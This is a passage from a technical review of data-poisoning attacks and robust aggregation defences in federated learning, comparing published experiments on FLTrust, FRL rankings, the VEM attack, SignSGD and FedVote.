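Knowledge of the honest updates helps the older attacks, though not always by much. Xie and colleagues let fake clients reconstruct training images from the first 40 shared models and use these instead of real data. On digits under the median, Fang and colleagues' attack then left the error at 4.7%, the same as without an attack, but the error was 8.4% when the attacker had every honest update. On Fashion-MNIST under trimmed mean, the reconstructed images worked nearly as well as the real updates, raising the error from 15.4% to 25.5%, compared with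 28.0% when the attacker had every honest update. Both effects are small beside PoisonedFL's, which uses no honest data. In these tests, how the attacker used successive rounds mattered more than what it knew about any single round.

More attackers usually do more damage. With 10,000 clients training on Purchase under SignGuard, XFED lowered accuracy by 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 73 when 20% were. On CIFAR10, fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones were enough for PoisonedFL to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. FoolsGold is an exception, because it did poorly against few attackers, better against more, and worse again when their share was high.

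### The same attack with different results

The settings of a simulation can decide whether an attack seems dangerous. Three of these papers ran *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR10 against a form of trimmed mean:

- Baruch and colleagues, who designed it, saw accuracy fall from about 60% to 33%.
- Xie and colleagues saw it fall from 65.3% to 64.8%.
- Mouri and colleagues saw it fall from 80.4% to 41.9%.

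Xie and colleagues used a smaller shift, 0.74 standard deviations instead of 1, and a smaller share of attackers. Their clients trained with a learning rate of 0.03, compared with 0.1 plus momentum in the first experiment and 1 in the third. Larger steps and momentum may amplify a constant push, but no experiment has isolated which of these differences matters.

PoisonedFL was much less effective when Mouri and colleagues retested it. On CIFAR10 it lowered accuracy by 6 points under FLTrust and 9 under FLAME, compared with 54 and 43 in the original experiments. One likely reason is that the retest ran for 255 rounds instead of 10,000, which gave the attack's small changes to the model less time to add up. Mouri and colleagues also call the attack highly sensitive to its parameters. For FLAME, a simpler explanation may be that the two papers tested different defences, since they describe different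 procedures. Mouri and colleagues say that FLAME rejects updates too far from the shared model, and do not mention angles.

PoisonedFL, XFED and the newest of the defences below each outperformed their rivals in experiments that their own designers set up. Designers know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune its rivals, so an older attack's poor result is weak evidence that the attack is harmless. Most of the models classify images of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and attackers usually make up between a tenth and a quarter of the simulated clients. Such tests can show that an attack is possible under stated conditions, but not how much damage to expect in a keyboard model trained on millions of phones.

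### Comparing a client with its own past

Since attacks gain from repetition, a server may be able to detect them by comparing rounds. FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, and the server then trains again from scratch. In Xie and colleagues' digit test, it restored full accuracy after Fang and colleagues' attack but failed completely against Min-Max and Min-Sum. It also classified every PoisonedFL client as honest, because PoisonedFL is designed to keep its clients' updates consistent across rounds.

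Xie and colleagues then built two detectors against their own attack, PoisonedFL. The first counts how many signs in a client's update change between rounds, since PoisonedFL's fake clients never change any. It found the fake clients reliably until the attacker reversed about 8% of the signs at random and gave those parameters tiny values. Detection then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the models. The second detector looks for clients with nearly identical updates, and the server was given the number of fake clients. The attacker defeated it by adding separate random noise to each fake update, with about 1.2 times the update's magnitude.

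Here a large number of parameters does help the attacker. Independent random vectors in a million dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the noise pushes the fake updates well apart. When the server averages many fake updates, the noise largely cancels and their common direction remains. Both defences thus failed against an attacker who knew of them. However, Xie and colleagues did not go on to redesign the detectors in response.

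### Trusted data and trusted clients

FLTrust performed best in Mouri and colleagues' tests, where XFED caused losses of 2 to 9 points on each of the six datasets. Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL defeated it. On the Purchase dataset, FLTrust assigned fake clients about the same trust scores on average as honest ones, though the fake clients' scores varied more from round to round. The attacker did not use knowledge of FLTrust in either paper.

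The defence depends on the server's data being representative. On Purchase, Mouri and colleagues varied the share of the server's 100 examples that came from a single class. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the accuracy lost to XFED rose from 9 to 17 points. They also object that a server holding client data contradicts the purpose of federated learning.

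*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal, relies on trusted clients instead of trusted data. It assumes that the server knows specific clients to be honest, at least two of them and at most half of all honest clients.

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and keeps only each update's position along them.
2. It takes the distance between two trusted clients as a guide to how far apart honest updates may lie, and groups updates that are close together.
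3. It keeps the group that fits the trusted clients, along with isolated points that may be honest.
4. A small generator network adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group. When the server groups everything again, these points can connect isolated honest clients to the rest.
5. The server averages the full updates of the real clients in the final group.

Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on CIFAR10 with 20 clients and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. Malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. Accuracy was 81.6% without an attack. With 10% of clients malicious, it was 81.0% under *A Little Is Enough* and 80.6% under Min-Max. Accuracy stayed above 80% even when 60% of clients were malicious, while with most of the other rules it fell below 20%. EnCAgg can work without an honest majority only because the server already knows that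 certain clients are honest, which is much easier to arrange among hospitals than among anonymous phones.

Looking at only two directions leaves the attacker all the others. Zhang and colleagues bound the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and a nearby honest one by

$$\gamma^2 \varepsilon^2 + 2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the grouping radius, $\gamma$ limits how far a group may extend, and $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest variance of the updates in any direction. The second term grows with the number of parameters. For ResNet-18 and 20 clients, it allows a distance of about 20,000 times $\sqrt{\lambda_2}$. The bound is far too loose, though, because 20 updates can vary in at most 19 directions, which leaves 17 beyond the two that the server examines. Replacing $d - 2$ with 17 reduces the distance to about 25 times $\sqrt{\lambda_2}$. The number of clients,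 not the number of parameters, then limits how far an attacker can hide outside the two directions. An attacker who knew the rule could still try to use that room by keeping its deviation smaller than the two largest variances. Zhang and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming that malicious clients do not know how the server aggregates.

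## Experiments that replace numerical updates with rankings

Most of the attacks above depend on tuning a step size, and Mozaffari and colleagues designed FRL to prevent this. Clients send the server only a ranking, so a malicious client has nothing to scale up. If poisoning works because the space of updates is large, FRL should resist it, and methods that shrink the space further should resist it better.

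### Training a network without changing its weights

FRL builds on a conjecture by Ramanujan and colleagues that a large network with random weights contains smaller networks that perform as well as a fully trained one. Training then consists of choosing which connections to keep, without changing the weights. Each connection has one weight, so a layer with $d$ connections has $d$ parameters.

1. Before the first round, the server sends every client the same random seed. Each client uses it to generate the same network and the same list of random scores.
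2. In each round, the server picks 25 clients and sends them the current ranking of the connections in each layer, from least to most useful. Each client hands out the scores in that order, so the top-ranked connection gets the highest score.
3. The client trains the scores on its own data. It runs each batch through the half of the network with the highest scores and raises the score of any connection whose inclusion would reduce the error.
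4. The client sorts the connections by their new scores and sends the server the order, but not the scores.
5. For each client, the server gives a connection one point for every connection ranked below it, so between 0 and $d - 1$ points. It adds up the points from all clients and sorts the connections by their totals, which gives the next ranking. The top half of each layer forms the shared model.

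Switching a connection on or off is not differentiable, so in the third step the client computes gradients as if the switch were the score itself. For each connection, it multiplies three numbers: the connection's weight, the output of the neuron where the connection starts, and the rate at which the error grows with the total input to the neuron where the connection ends. The client then lowers the score by this product times a step size. If the product is negative, including the connection would reduce the error, and the score rises. Connections outside the top half also get new scores this way, so they can return later.

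FRL's accuracy depends heavily on how the random weights are distributed. On CIFAR10, it reached 85.3% when all weights in a layer had the same magnitude and random signs, nearly matching the 85.4% of plain federated averaging. With two versions of normally distributed weights, it reached 82.0% and 63.6%. Keeping between 40% and 70% of the connections worked best.

Mozaffari and colleagues illustrate a round with six connections, numbered 0 to 5, and three clients. The round starts from the ranking 2, 3, 0, 5, 1, 4, so the current model consists of connections 5, 1 and 4. After training, the first client sends 4, 0, 2, 3, 5, 1. It now ranks connection 4 as least useful, so that connection gets no points, while connection 1 gets five.

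| Connection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from client 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Points from clients 2 and 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

Sorting the totals gives the new ranking 0, 2, 4, 5, 3, 1. The server keeps connections 5, 3 and 1, so connection 3 has replaced connection 4.

In this protocol, every client assigns exactly 15 points and can give no connection more than five. An attacker who wants to promote one connection has to demote others. The attacker also cannot send an extreme value like the −54 that let one client outweigh four honest ones under a plain average.

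### The chance that a good connection loses

Mozaffari and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the server drops a connection that it should keep. They simplify the vote for this purpose. Each client says only whether a connection belongs in the top half, and the server keeps it if more than half of the clients say yes. Suppose an honest client votes for a good connection with probability $p$. A malicious client trains honestly, reverses its result and therefore votes for it with probability $1 - p$. If a share $\alpha$ of $n$ clients is malicious, then

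$$P[\text{connection dropped}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\big(n\,(p + \alpha(1 - 2p) - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2}} .$$

For 25 clients, five of them malicious, and $p = 0.8$, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The 20 honest clients cast 16 votes for the connection on average and the five malicious ones cast one, which makes 17.
2. The variance of the number of votes is $25 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 4$, so the standard deviation is 2.
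3. The server drops the connection if the count falls below 12.5, which is 4.5 below the average.
4. The bound is half of $2/4.5$, or about 0.22.

The bound is loose, mostly because the inequality behind it uses only the mean and variance of the vote count. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability is about 1.5%.

The bound depends strongly on $p$, however, and rises to 0.82 at $p = 0.6$. At this value, if the five malicious clients all vote against a connection they want to remove, the server drops it 58% of the time, compared with 15% if all 25 clients are honest. A network has many connections that are only slightly more useful than the ones it leaves out, and for these $p$ must be close to one half. An average value of $p$ is therefore a poor estimate of $p$ for the connections that an attacker would choose.

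The bound does not necessarily also cover the real server. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that it does because positions carry more information than yes-or-no votes. They call the real rule a majority vote, but it is a sum of positions, which voting theorists call a Borda count, and a Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose four honest clients and one malicious client rank six connections from least to most important. The honest clients all send the order a, b, c, d, e, f, so they agree that the model should contain d, e and f. The malicious client puts c at the top and d at the bottom. Connection c then has $4 \times 2 + 5 = 13$ points and d has $4 \times 3 + 0 = 12$, so the server keeps c instead of d, even though d would have won a majority vote by four to one.

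### What happened under attack

Mozaffari and colleagues compared FRL with trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and SignSGD, a method in which clients send only the sign of each parameter's change and the server follows the majority. They also tested a sparse variant of FRL in which each client ranks only its top half of the connections and the server gives the rest no points. They divided CIFAR10 unevenly among 1,000 clients. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is already divided by writer among 3,400 clients. Training ran for 2,000 rounds, with 25 clients in each round. The table gives accuracy for different shares of malicious clients. The main results in the final paper match those in the 2021 preprint.

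| Method | CIFAR10: none | 10% | 20% | FEMNIST: none | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 | 85.2 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.7 | 58.8 | 25.6 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 23.7 |
| SignSGD | 79.1 | 39.7 | 10.0 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| FRL | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 65.8 |
| Sparse FRL, top half | 77.6 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 60.4 |

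FRL had the highest accuracy under attack in every column. On CIFAR10 with 20% malicious clients, its accuracy was about 44 percentage points higher than Multi-Krum's, even though Multi-Krum's server was given the exact share of attackers and FRL's was not. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, Multi-Krum was almost as accurate under attack, at 97.9% compared with 98.7% for FRL.

However, the methods did not all face the same attack. Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum faced the optimised attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and SignSGD faced one that its designers had proposed. Against FRL, malicious clients trained honestly, combined their rankings and sent the result in reverse order. Mozaffari and colleagues call this the worst case, because the server adds up positions and reversal lowers the totals of all the good connections. If a stronger attack exists, FRL's results in the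 table are too favourable.

Rankings offered less protection against backdoors. In one test, attackers tried to make the model classify CIFAR10 images with a striped wall in the background as birds. They did not scale their updates under either method. With 2% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 82.7% of test images under plain averaging and 49.2% under FRL. With 10% malicious, it worked on 95.7% and 91.2%. The test images were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, but a second backdoor, which made the model classify pictures of a particular airline's planes as trucks, had similar success rates of 94.0% and 90.3% with 10% malicious. The attackers produced their updates by training on mislabelled images, not by searching the update space, so reducing the size of that space did little to hinder them.

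### Counting the possible updates

To test the explanation itself, we can count how many updates each method allows. A layer with $d$ connections has $d!$ possible rankings. Writing down one of them takes at least $\log_2(d!)$ bits, which for large $d$ is about

$$d\,(\log_2 d - 1.44).$$

Ranking a million connections takes about 18.5 bits per connection, compared with 32 for a standard floating-point number and one for a sign. In the sparse variant, a client ranks only half a million of them, which takes about 9.7 bits per connection, averaged over the full million.

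The reduction from floats to rankings is therefore modest. It looks much larger in the comparison between 24 rankings and $2^{128}$ combinations of floats because that example has only four connections. With four connections, a ranking carries 1.1 bits per connection, 28 times less than a float. With a million connections, the ratio falls to 1.7, and the number of possible rankings has more than five million digits, so an attacker could not run out of options.

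The accuracy losses also don't follow the order that the explanation predicts. If fewer possible updates meant more robustness, SignSGD would lose the least accuracy, followed by sparse FRL and then FRL. On CIFAR10 with 10% malicious clients, SignSGD lost 39.4 points, sparse FRL lost 35.9 and FRL lost only 6.3. SignSGD and sparse FRL even lost more than trimmed mean (28.6) and Multi-Krum (25.9), which accept any list of floats. The pattern is weaker on FEMNIST, where sparse FRL lost less than FRL (14.8 points compared with 18.4) with 20% malicious clients.

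FRL protects the server by sorting the scores, whether the client or the server does the sorting, and not by limiting the number of messages a client may send. If clients sent their scores as floats and the server sorted them, the protocol would allow as many possible updates as before FRL, but every client would have exactly the same influence on the model as it has now.

### What else changed besides the count

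Mozaffari and colleagues ran an experiment in which clients chose connections in a fixed random network, as in FRL, but sent their scores as floats for the server to average. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 84.2% without an attack and 10.0%, the level of guessing, with 10% malicious clients. Training by choosing connections therefore gives no protection on its own, so FRL's protection must come from the rankings, the sum of positions or both.

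The obvious difference between the two versions is that rankings cap each client's influence. One malicious client can send scores large enough to outweigh everyone else's in an average, but its ranking can change a connection's total by at most $d - 1$ points. In terms of the three meanings of "large", this narrows the accepted range. The experiment does not show whether rankings are needed for this, because it did not include capped floats, such as scores that the server clips to a fixed interval before averaging.

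A cap alone does not explain the results either, since SignSGD also limits each client to one vote per parameter. The difference may come from what clients vote on. In SignSGD they vote on the next change to each parameter, and late in training honest clients may be almost evenly split, which lets a small minority decide. FRL clients vote on the complete order of the connections. Because they all start from the same ranking and train only briefly, their rankings should remain similar, making it harder for a minority to change the result. This would fit the theoretical results, in which an attacker's leeway depends on how much honest clients differ, but nobody has directly compared how much honest clients agree under the two methods.

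Sparse FRL has the same network and almost the same voting rule as FRL, so it comes closest to a test in which only the number of possible updates changes. But it also discards information that would have helped honest clients counter the attacker. A connection that narrowly misses a client's top half gets no points from that client, just like the least useful one. Mozaffari and colleagues say that the adversary gains influence because half of the ranks are missing.

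SignSGD and sparse FRL also trained less well than FRL, with accuracy on CIFAR10 six to eight points lower even without an attack. A method that trains poorly may leave honest clients less certain about which connections or directions are right, which would lower $p$ in the bound above. The paper describes sparse FRL as very close to FRL even when clients send only the top 10% of their rankings, but its results show accuracy on CIFAR10 falling to 27.5% in that case, again without an attack.

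These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of dimension. The attacked networks had between 1.6 and 5.3 million parameters and were trained on different tasks. Mozaffari and colleagues also used FRL to train networks of up to 21 million parameters, but only to show that accuracy without an attack stays close to that of plain averaging.

### Why reversing the ranking is a weak attack

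Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, showed that the reversal attack was far from the worst case. The example with four honest clients and connections a to f shows why. If the malicious client reverses the honest order, the totals are 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. The gaps between connections shrink, but the order does not change, so the server still keeps d, e and f. The malicious client gave five points to a, which was too far behind to benefit, and only three to c, which was the closest to being kept.

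The same holds for any number of connections when honest clients agree. Let $r$ be a connection's position in the honest order, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If a share $\alpha$ of clients reverses this order, the connection's average position is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,r + \alpha\,(1 - r) = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,r .$$

This still increases with $r$ as long as $\alpha$ is below one half, so the attackers change nothing. But honest clients disagree in practice, which is why reversal had some effect in the experiments.

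A better attacker concentrates on connections near the selection boundary, the line between those the server keeps and those it leaves out. Let $\bar w_v$ be the points that connection $v$ gets from honest clients. Let $\bar w_{\min}$ be the lowest total among the connections that honest clients would keep and $\bar w_{\max}$ the highest among the rest. Gong and colleagues prove that $f$ malicious clients can move $v$ across the boundary only if

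$$\bar w_{\max} - f(d-1) \;<\; \bar w_v \;<\; \bar w_{\min} + f(d-1) .$$

To remove a connection, each attacker can rank it last and a rival from the other side of the cutoff first. Compared with a tie, this changes the difference between their scores by at most $d - 1$ points, so the $f$ attackers have a combined budget of $f(d-1)$. Connections whose lead over such a rival is within this budget are vulnerable, and the others are safe for that round.

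Gong and colleagues found that one malicious client among 25 made 11% of connections vulnerable in a digit network and 10% in a CIFAR10 network. When 40% of clients were malicious, every connection was vulnerable. A rough calculation for one attacker gives a share close to the 10–11% observed. If the 24 honest clients agreed completely, neighbouring connections would be 24 points apart, and the attacker could reach $d/24$ places on either side of the boundary, or about 8% of the layer in total. Disagreement among honest clients brings the connections' point totals closer together, so the real share should be somewhat higher.

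The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Each malicious client can rank only one connection at the top and one at the bottom, so it cannot push every vulnerable connection as far as the budget would let it push a single one. A connection is vulnerable if the attacker could flip it by concentrating on it, but the attacker may not be able to flip all 10% at once.

### Optimising over rankings

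The attack that Gong and colleagues built on this result, Vulnerable Edge Manipulation (VEM), does not need to see honest updates.

1. The attacker estimates the honest totals. It can scale up the totals of its own clients, or start from the last global ranking and subtract what its own clients contributed.
2. It applies the condition above to find the vulnerable connections in each layer.
3. It looks for new positions for these connections that move their totals as far as possible from the honest ones.
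4. It inserts the new positions into its clients' honest rankings and leaves the safe connections where they were.

The first step's estimate is accurate when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. In Gong and colleagues' tests, it identified about 99% of the vulnerable connections. The last step keeps most of each ranking plausible. The attacker can make the update harder to notice by manipulating a narrower band around the boundary.

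The third step maximises the same distance as many attacks on numerical updates:

$$\max_{\tilde R_1, \dots, \tilde R_f} \big\| W^v - \tilde W^v \big\|_2 .$$

Here $\tilde R_1, \dots, \tilde R_f$ are the malicious rankings, and $W^v$ and $\tilde W^v$ are the totals of the vulnerable connections without and with the attack. Rankings are discrete, so the attacker cannot improve one by small steps along a gradient. Gong and colleagues therefore use a continuous relaxation. They write a ranking as a square table with a row for each position and a column for each connection. Each row and column contains a single 1, with 0s elsewhere. They then allow fractions, as long as each row and column still adds up to 1.

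To produce such a table, the attacker starts with arbitrary numbers $x$, replaces each with $e^{x/\tau}$, and alternately divides the rows and the columns by their sums until the sums converge to 1. A smaller $\tau$ brings the result closer to a true ranking. For two connections and a starting table with $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the diagonal entries become 0.71 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.9999 with $\tau = 0.1$. Since every operation is differentiable, the attacker can adjust the starting numbers by gradient steps. At the end, a standard matching algorithm turns the fractions into the closest true ranking.

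An attacker can therefore optimise over rankings even though they are discrete. For this objective, the relaxation should not be necessary. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of squared differences between a list and a reordering of it is largest when the reordering pairs the largest values with the smallest. If the attackers may only exchange the positions that the vulnerable connections already hold, the exact solution is for each attacker to assign those positions in the reverse order of the connections' combined totals, which takes a single sort. The relaxed version needs much more computation. For a million vulnerable connections, its table has a trillion entries, so an attacker would have to treat a large layer in parts. A larger space makes this kind of search harder, as it did for Fang and colleagues.

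In Gong and colleagues' comparison on the digits, VEM did more than twice as much damage as a simpler attack that only reverses the vulnerable connections. If that attack already comes close to solving the stated problem, better optimisation cannot explain the gap. The simpler attack may reverse each client's own order rather than the combined one, or the numerical search may end at a different solution that happens to flip more connections. Either is possible because total distance is only a proxy for the number of flips.

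### How much damage VEM does

Gong and colleagues measure attack impact as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{accuracy without attack} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} \times 100\% .$$

An impact of 50% on a model with 80% accuracy means that accuracy falls to 40%. The main tests used 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, with 25 clients taking part in each of 500 rounds. The data was spread evenly across clients because such training is the hardest to poison. The table shows results against FRL without additional defences. EMNIST is another set of handwritten characters. To use noise and Min-Max against FRL, the experiments applied them to the scores and then sorted the scores to produce rankings.

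| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Impact of reversal | Impact of random noise | Impact of Min-Max | Impact of VEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 85.3 | 14.4 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 71.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 9.6 | 31.2 | 18.7 | 50.8 |
| EMNIST | 78.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 55.9 |

On CIFAR10, VEM lowers FRL's accuracy from 85.3% to about 24%. In Mozaffari and colleagues' experiments with the same share of attackers, Multi-Krum ended at 25.6% and trimmed mean at 20.5%. The two papers divided the data differently and trained for different lengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of FRL's advantage over these rules seems to disappear when the attack is designed for FRL. FRL still prevents a single client from taking over the model completely, which plain averaging allows.

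The reversal column partly replicates the original result. It shows an impact of 14.4% on CIFAR10, close to the 18.5% implied by the drop from 85.3% to 69.5% that Mozaffari and colleagues reported. Their measurement was probably sound, but the attack they tested was weak.

The results for random noise are more surprising. The attack requires no knowledge of honest updates and no optimisation, yet on CIFAR10 it did more than three times as much damage as reversal. This may be because reversal preserves the order of connections when honest clients agree, whereas random positions can change the order near the boundary. This very simple attack already existed in 2023 and would have shown then that reversal was not the worst case on CIFAR10. However, noise did little damage on the two sets of handwritten characters.

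Gong and colleagues report an overall impact of 53.23% for VEM across all datasets and servers, 3.7 times that of existing attacks. The results table in an earlier version of their paper gives slightly different averages, about 56% for VEM and 14% for the six other attacks, so the factor of 3.7 appears to compare VEM with the average of the other attacks. Against FRL, VEM did 1.4 times as much damage as the strongest other attack on CIFAR10, 1.6 times as much on Fashion-MNIST, 3.8 times on EMNIST and 15 times on the digits, with the strongest attack chosen separately for each dataset.

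On the digits, an attack's impact also depended heavily on which connections it targeted. Full reversal had an impact of 0.6%, optimising over all connections 24.0%, reversing only the vulnerable ones 24.8%, and VEM 55.8%. VEM replaced about 30% of the connections that the server would otherwise have kept, while the other attacks replaced less than 20%. When the attackers took part in only a fifth of the rounds, VEM had an impact of 15.3%.

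### Attempts to defend the ranking

Gong and colleagues combined FRL with seven defences made for numerical updates, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold. None reduced VEM's impact below 40% on any of the four datasets. Rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median, did not fit the protocol, nor did limits on the length of an update. Every complete ranking has the same length, so a length limit would accept either all rankings or none.

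They also designed a defence against their own attack. For each pair of clients, the server counts the connections that both rank in their top half. It then splits the clients into two groups by their average overlap and discards the group that overlaps less. On Fashion-MNIST, VEM's impact fell only from 50.8% to 50.0%. On CIFAR10, the impact fell from 71.7% to 65.1%, but the defence also lowered accuracy without an attack from 85.3% to 75.6% and made training ten times slower.

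The defence fails because honest clients also disagree about connections near the boundary, so a malicious ranking that differs from the others only there looks much like an honest one. Consistent with this explanation, VEM became more effective on the digits as clients' data became more heterogeneous. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* also exploits disagreement among honest clients, although an attacker who submits rankings can't choose a continuous step size as that attack does.

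*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) extends the attack and is meant to steer an FRL model to an accuracy the attacker chooses, rather than make the model as bad as possible. The core of the method reorders connections without computationally intensive optimisation, which is more evidence that attackers can exploit rankings without a continuous space to search. The attack's error stayed small against two recent defences, FoundationFL and FLCert. However, Gong presents this attack as joint work, so it is not an independent check of the VEM results.

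## Experiments with signs, sparse updates, norm limits and low-dimensional training

FRL changes several things at once, but other methods restrict updates in simpler ways. Some reduce each value to its sign, some limit the update's length, and some change only part of the model. Engineers designed several of these methods to save bandwidth, but experiments with them also test whether a smaller update space makes poisoning harder.

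### One vote per parameter

In SignSGD, clients send only the signs of their gradients, and the server moves each parameter by the same fixed amount in the direction most clients chose for it. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) points out that this takes 32 times less communication than sending full-precision numbers and prevents any single client from having too much power.

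With an odd number of clients, SignSGD's majority vote gives the sign of the coordinate-wise median but discards its size. Suppose three honest clients send updates of −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 for a parameter, and two malicious clients send −5. The median is −0.001, so a server that uses the median barely moves the parameter. Under SignSGD, the vote is three to two for −1, and the parameter moves a full step the wrong way. Restricting clients to signs makes this attack more effective, because a nearly tied vote moves the parameter as far as a unanimous one.

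Discarding the size can also mislead the server when nobody attacks. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient that equals 50 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Its average is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative. Clients with heterogeneous data may produce the same pattern if a few send large updates in one direction and the rest send small updates in the other.

The number of malicious clients a vote can tolerate depends on what those clients know. Suppose seven clients vote, three of them are malicious, and each honest client gets the sign of the true gradient right 60% of the time.

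1. If each malicious client computes its own sign and inverts it, it still votes correctly 40% of the time. The expected number of correct votes is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6, just over half.
2. If the malicious clients know the true sign and all vote against it, the expected number is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the wrong side usually wins.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges against attackers of the first kind as long as they are a minority. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, proved a result for the second. If honest clients are right with probability $p$ and a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, the correct side wins on average when $(1 - \alpha)p > \tfrac{1}{2}$, or

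$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p} .$$

The tolerated share is 44% at $p = 0.9$, 17% at $p = 0.6$ and 9% at $p = 0.55$. The formula does not include the number of parameters. However, both proofs assume that each client's batch holds as many examples as there are training rounds, and few phones could provide that many.

### How close the votes are

The value of $p$ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the true gradient for a parameter divided by the standard deviation of a client's estimate. Bernstein and colleagues measured this ratio while training an image classifier on CIFAR10. It fell below 1.15 for every parameter by about the 40th pass over the data and stayed there. This supports the earlier suggestion that honest SignSGD clients become more evenly split late in training.

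For a parameter with a ratio of 0.1 and normally distributed noise, $p$ is about 0.54, and malicious clients can tie the vote on average if they make up 7.4% of all clients. A batch eight times as large raises the ratio to 0.28 and the share needed for a tie to about 18%.

Mengoli and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They trained a digit classifier with about 1.2 million parameters on 27 clients. The malicious clients pooled their own gradient estimates and all voted against the result.

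- With batches of 64 images, training failed when more than 33% of clients were malicious.
- With batches of 256, it failed at 48%.
- With batches of 512, it still produced a useful model at 48%, or 13 of the 27 clients.

When 13 of 27 clients are attackers, the formula requires honest clients to be right more than 96% of the time. The model may have needed less than that because it can learn digits even if the server gets some parameters wrong, and because the attackers only estimated the true gradient. Mengoli and colleagues ran each setting once and split one dataset evenly among clients. Larger batches remove only chance differences between clients, so they would help less if the clients' data came from different distributions.

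Bernstein and colleagues ran a larger test on ImageNet photographs with seven machines. The network still learned when three of them inverted their signs, although it needed a smaller step size to train stably. In a CIFAR10 test with seven machines, accuracy collapsed under Multi-Krum when there were more attackers than the two it was set to tolerate, but fell more gradually under the majority vote. The attackers in these experiments used the weaker kind of attack, in which each inverts or randomises its own estimate.

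Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* that even this attack can do serious damage when there are few clients. They trained a network with 11.2 million parameters on CIFAR10 and measured how long SignSGD took to reach set levels of accuracy. The third column below gives the chance that the vote on a parameter is correct, assuming that honest clients are right 80% of the time and attackers invert their own signs.

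| Clients | Malicious | Chance of a correct vote | Highest recorded level reached | Next level, never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 78% | 79% | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| 9 | 2 | 89% | 89% | none recorded |

The order of the results matches the calculation, though the batch sizes differed, so the real probabilities did too. The network, the number of parameters and the two possible values for each parameter stayed the same, but training went well or failed depending on how close the votes were.

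Sohn and colleagues make honest votes more reliable by giving each portion of the data to several clients and having each client send only the majority vote over its portions. Training reached 88% accuracy with three of nine clients malicious when each client processed two portions on average. The method does not carry over to ordinary federated learning, because the clients would have to share their data. Sohn and colleagues also assume that the attacker corrupts messages in transit and that the clients are honest.

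These results help explain why SignSGD did so badly in Mozaffari and colleagues' comparison, where 20% malicious clients reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing. Each of the 1,000 clients had only about 50 CIFAR10 images on average, so the signs sent by honest clients were probably much less reliable than in tests with a few machines and large, similar datasets.

SignSGD also lets a malicious client cast its full vote against every parameter at once, which a ranking does not allow.

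### Votes on the weights themselves

In signSGD, clients vote on the next change to each parameter. *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes FedVote, in which clients vote on the model's weights instead.

1. The server sends a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, which is the share of clients that last voted for +1.
2. The client converts these numbers into ordinary weights between −1 and 1 and trains them on its data.
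3. It rounds each weight to −1 or +1 at random, with probabilities that keep the expected value the same. A weight of 0.6, for instance, becomes +1 with probability 0.8.
4. The server counts the votes and sends out the new shares.

FedVote limits the whole model as well as the change in one round, because no weight can leave the range from −1 to 1. With SignSGD, a parameter can keep moving as long as training continues. At a step size of 0.0001, the default that Bernstein and colleagues suggest, attackers who push a parameter the same way for 10,000 rounds move it by 1. Attackers can still do harm in FedVote by giving weights the wrong sign.

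Yue and colleagues prove that FedVote gives the same result in expectation as averaging the clients' weights, and they infer that it should be about as fragile as plain averaging. This does not follow, because the known attack on plain averaging needs one client to send an extreme value, and one of 31 FedVote clients can change a weight's share of the vote by only 1/31. FedVote is therefore close to averaging capped floats, which Mozaffari and colleagues did not test in their experiments on FRL. Its accuracy still dropped quickly as the number of attackers rose, so capping each value did not protect the average from many attackers.

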